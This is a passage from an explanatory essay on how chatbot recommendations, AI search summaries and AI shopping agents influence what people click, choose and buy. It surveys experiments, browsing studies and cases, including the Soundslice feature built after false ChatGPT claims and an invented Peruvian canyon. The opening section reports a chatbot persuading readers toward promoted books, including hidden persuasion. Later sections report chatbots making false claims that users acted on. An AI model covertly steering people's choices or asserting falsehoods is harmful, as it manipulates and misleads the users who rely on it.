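share choosing a promoted book = *a* + 0.2 × (1 − *a*)

This gives an *a* of about 0.52 for open persuasion, 0.26 for hidden persuasion and 0.09 for placement alone. Only the first is above that example's threshold of 0.5.

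The stakes were also very low. Readers could later keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and more than 60% of each group took the dollar. Readers the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, so persuasion didn't noticeably reduce how much they valued their choice. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. People may be much harder to persuade about a car or a move to another city, where a mistake matters more.

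### Reading the summary and stopping there

A second experiment measured how an AI summary affects what people look at next. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Other participants saw Google as usual.

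Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results when they saw the overview, 38% fewer than the 0.61 they clicked when the extension hid it. Agarwal (2026) later gave a revised figure of 39.8%. Clicks on advertisements didn't change, and people without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found a similar pattern in the browsing records of an American panel. People clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits. This comparison alone can't show that overviews reduce clicks, because Google may show them for questions that need fewer clicks, but the experiment suggests that they cause much of the difference.

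Neither study shows that people act on the summary. Most searches aren't requests for recommendations, and someone who doesn't click may have lost interest. But people who read only the summary have fewer chances to notice that the maker of the top product wrote the list it was based on.

### Do choices become more alike?

If a chatbot gave each person different advice, it could influence everyone strongly and still leave the market as varied as before. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI makes people's choices more alike. They asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Some saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order chosen by ChatGPT, and some in an order ChatGPT had adapted to them.

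The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied people's choices were. An AI agent that chose on a person's behalf, with no information about them, picked titles 2.2 standard deviations more popular than people's own choices. An agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked less popular titles than people did, but it narrowed the range of each person's choices more than the first agent did.

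In a companion study, Matz and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly choose between two Facebook pages that the same person already followed, using data from 1,000 people. Its choices leaned towards popular pages even when it had a description of the person, though personalisation more than halved this effect. Personalised choices were therefore slightly less distinctive than people's own in this study, but more distinctive in the other.

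People who saw ChatGPT's preferred order could still browse all 150 titles, whereas an agent's user sees only what the agent picks. Someone who asks a chatbot for five films makes the final choice but never sees the other 145. Neither study tested this last situation, which is the most common.

The Washington Post ran a much larger experiment on news before launching its AI search feature. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) covers 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site in October and early November 2024. About 29% saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles, placed above the usual results. According to the paper's subtitle, AI search "diversifies collective attention and raises shared information consumption".

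These two effects can happen together if each person reads more. Suppose everyone reads one article, and 40% choose article A, 30% B and 30% C. Two readers then have a 34% chance of having read the same article. If everyone instead reads three of six equally popular articles, attention is more evenly spread, but two readers have a 95% chance of sharing at least one. News may therefore be a poor guide to choices where people can take only one option, such as which city a family lives in.

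### When AI agents do the buying

An AI agent that chooses and pays for a product completes the sale without anyone having to follow its advice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study which products agents choose. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one for a typical customer. The researchers shuffled the positions and, in some trials, randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

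They described the results with a *conditional logit* model, which gives each product a score *U* based on these features. The probability that the agent buys product *j* is

P(*j*) = *e*^(*U*ⱼ) / (sum of *e*^*U* over all eight products)

A feature that adds *β* to the score multiplies the odds of a purchase by *e*^*β*. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.897, multiplying the odds by about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance of being bought, or odds of 1 to 9, would rise to odds of 6.7 to 9, or about 43%. The same badge would raise that 10% chance to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% for GPT-4.1.

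Agents respond strongly to the shop's own published judgment. They also prefer products with many reviews. By the study's estimates, doubling the number of reviews would raise a 10% chance of purchase to between 13% and 16%, depending on the model. A product with more reviews could therefore sell more and gain still more reviews, as with heavily reviewed restaurants, though the experiment ran for only one round.

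The three models favoured quite different products. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials with fitness watches, compared with about 25% for the other two. Some products, such as the Amazon Basics stapler, never sold. The researchers didn't run the same test on people, so they can't say whether agents concentrate sales more than human shoppers do.

Sales also shifted when the model changed. Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with the same products. The Fitbit Versa lost about 25 percentage points of market share, and a Kenmore washing machine lost about 26. The best-selling toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the official release favoured those in the top row. If 30%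 of customers delegated their purchases to this agent, the Fitbit Versa would lose 7.5 points of the whole market without any change to the watch or its price.

By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each behaved almost the same in late September 2025 as in August. Agents' preferences may therefore be stable for months and then jump when a company releases a new version. U.S. News also changes its ranking formula, but it announces the new weights.

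*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) shows that the wording of a request matters too. The researchers asked models about brands in 42 categories. When asked to name a brand, models mostly gave market leaders such as Google and McDonald's, and each repeated its usual answer 89% of the time. When asked for a list of recommendations and then for one pick from it, a model chose that usual brand 31% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw from the list. The picks were more often brands with a specialist following, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo and the running shoe company Brooks.

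A company that tracks how often chatbots name it could thus learn little about how often the chatbots would buy from it. The same paper reports that Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web but never did in a check of all 42 categories. New web pages would not have influenced those picks.

In a simulated market, buyers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that most models contacted only a few businesses and tended to accept early offers. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value buyers received fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are old, and newer agents may search more thoroughly. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), an overview of this research, finds early signs that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but notes that few researchers have studied how this would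 affect real markets.

### From the answer to the product page

Most people still do their own shopping. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tracked what people in two English-speaking countries did after asking ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots for advice. The participants had agreed to share their conversations and browsing. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of tracking.

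The researchers looked at answers that named a specific product at one of 20 large retailers. They kept those where the chatbot brought up the shop and the person hadn't visited it in the past week. For comparison, they used the same person's browsing two, three and four weeks earlier. The results for July to October 2026, per 100 answers, were:

| Within one day | Earlier weeks | After the answer |
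|---|---|---|
| Searched for the product's name | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Opened any product page at the shop | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Opened the named product's page | 0.02 | 2.07 |

Only about two answers in 100 led to a visit to the product's page. But many people who ask aren't ready to buy that day, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 61.2% in the book experiment, where everyone had to choose. Of the people who opened a product page at the shop, 44% looked at a product from their own answer. When the researchers substituted a similar answer given to someone else, the share fell to 1.5%. Data from February to June gave almost the same result.

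The substitution shows that people weren't just visiting the most popular products in a category. Iannelli and Ai also checked whether people had already decided what to buy, and found that shoppers had mentioned only 8% of the matched products earlier in the conversation. But a shopper's needs could still affect both the chatbot's answer and the visit. Someone who wants a light running watch with 30 hours of battery life might have found the same watch through Google. Only an experiment that varied which suitable watch the chatbot named could rule that out.

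People also kept browsing after they arrived, looking at two or more products on 31.4% of these visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. This suggests that people often add a chatbot's recommendation to their shortlist rather than treat it as the final choice. The researchers couldn't see purchases, and they withheld the panel's size for commercial reasons.

The effect of a chatbot's recommendation is easy to overstate. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), an earlier study of brands by the same authors, found that visits to a brand's website rose by 2.37 percentage points in the week after a chatbot mentioned it. But visits were already 1.68 points above normal in the three days before the mention. Many of the mentions were also incidental, as when someone who already had Netflix asked about a download.

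When the researchers counted only recommendations to people with no recent contact with the recommended brand, searches for its name rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Visits to its website rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and visits to its products at other retailers from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches for similar brands that the same answers left out rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so a general increase in shopping is an unlikely explanation.

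Searches rose by about the same amount whether the chatbot named a brand first, second or later. This fits the small effect of placement in the book experiment. It also makes visibility share a better measure than position. The study found no sign that a mention helped famous brands more or less than obscure ones. Famous brands may still gain more in total because chatbots mention them more often.

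ChatGPT users responded much more strongly to recommendations than Gemini users, but there was no significant difference among people who used both. The overall difference may simply reflect that ChatGPT's users browse more.

### Why a referral is not a caused sale

A shop can easily count visitors who click a link in a chatbot's answer, so most sales figures are based on these referrals. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, examined 12 months of data from 973 shopping sites with combined revenue of $20 billion. They found just over 50,000 purchases through ChatGPT links and 164 million through traditional channels, or one ChatGPT purchase for every 3,300 traditional ones. Digiday reports that visitors from ChatGPT in the working paper bought less often than those from every other channel except paid social media.

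Schulze thinks chatbots currently add little to simple purchases but can help people compare complex products, according to Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026). If so, chatbots might also influence important decisions, though Schulze's view is about products, not universities or cities.

Referrals can overstate a chatbot's influence because some people who click would have bought the product anyway. They can also understate it, because most people don't use the link. In the product study, Iannelli and Ai found that 89% of visits after a recommendation showed no sign of a chatbot's link, and more than half of all visits followed a web search. Suppose a shop records 20 sales through chatbot links, but 12 would have happened anyway. If chatbots also led to 30 sales through ordinary searches, they caused 38 sales, 18 more than the shop recorded.

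Chatbots send people to other websites less often than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. A ChatGPT session can contain several questions, so the gap per question may be larger. Visit records can also change for technical reasons. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) reported that the share of one website's ChatGPT visitors who engaged with a page rose from 49% in January to 90% in May. Much of that increase came when the site changed how it filtered out automated visits.

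Conversation logs, by contrast, contain the advice but seldom the user's decision. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 317 records held by Aiso, another company that sells visibility tracking. He found 67 separate requests for help with a purchase, mostly about places to stay. The chatbot offered options in 52 of them, but nobody reported buying anything. In 49 cases, the user never returned to the subject, so the log can't show what they did. The records also can't show what share of all conversations concern purchases, because Aiso selected them for commercial relevance.

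Surveys find far more buyers. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. The same share had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them. But these people may have asked for advice many times. If someone follows a chatbot's advice with probability *q* each time and asks *m* times, then

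P(followed at least once) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

Someone who makes 17 requests and has a 5% chance of following the advice each time has a 58% chance of following it at least once. Most people in a survey could therefore say they have followed a chatbot's advice even if people ignore it 95% of the time.

### A missing feature and a missing canyon

In one well-documented case, people acted on a chatbot's false claim about a website, and its developers then added the missing feature. Soundslice turns photographs of sheet music into music that people can play back and edit. In 2025 Adrian Holovaty, one of its developers, noticed that users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. Holovaty (2025) explains in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that the screenshots showed ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters.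 ChatGPT had been wrongly telling people that Soundslice could play it.

Holovaty and his colleagues considered putting up a warning, but decided to build the feature. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy even in Merton's narrow sense, since a false claim became true because people acted on it. The cause is unusually clear because Holovaty says the feature had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year. He had mixed feelings about building it in response to misinformation.

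It took very few people to bring this about. PC Gamer quotes Holovaty as saying that the site received about five to ten such images a day for a month or two, or between 150 and 600 in total. A small company could see what these users wanted and provide it cheaply, but a city would not build a metro just because 600 people wrongly believed it had one.

Travellers have also acted on false information. Gongora Meza, a guide in Peru, told the BBC that two tourists had shown him a screenshot describing the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". There is no such place, and he said the name combined two unrelated ones. ZME Science, which quotes him, reports that the pair had spent nearly $160 on transport to a rural road. The AI Incident Database attributes the payment to one of them and says only that the description was "purportedly" written by AI. The guide's account is good evidence that the tourists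 believed the description, but it doesn't show which chatbot, if any, wrote it.

Even if a chatbot did invent the canyon, this isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the canyon still doesn't exist despite the money and time the tourists spent. The prophecy would become self-fulfilling if so many visitors came that someone in the area gave a real canyon that name, built a path and sold tickets.

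### Looking for lasting effects

No known study has traced a lasting change in the fortunes of a city, company or product to a language model's recommendations. Soundslice gained a feature, but Holovaty's account doesn't show whether that brought it more customers in the long run. The browsing studies follow people for a day or a week and don't record purchases, and the shopping agents spent no real money.

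A direct test would randomise which of several equally suitable products a chatbot recommends, then record what people buy. Iannelli and Ai propose such an experiment. Retailers could run it on their own sites, where they can see purchases. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments on an online shopping platform with millions of users, but these measured whether AI tools affected sales, not whether a recommended product kept its lead.

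Researchers could also study what happens when a company changes its chatbot's model, as Google did when it switched free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite in October 2026. If they had recorded which brands each model recommended, they could check whether sales rose for the brands that Flash-Lite recommended more often, compared with similar brands whose visibility didn't change. This would work best for products that people buy often. It would work less well for cities, because people take months or years to decide where to live, and the company may change the model several more times before they move.
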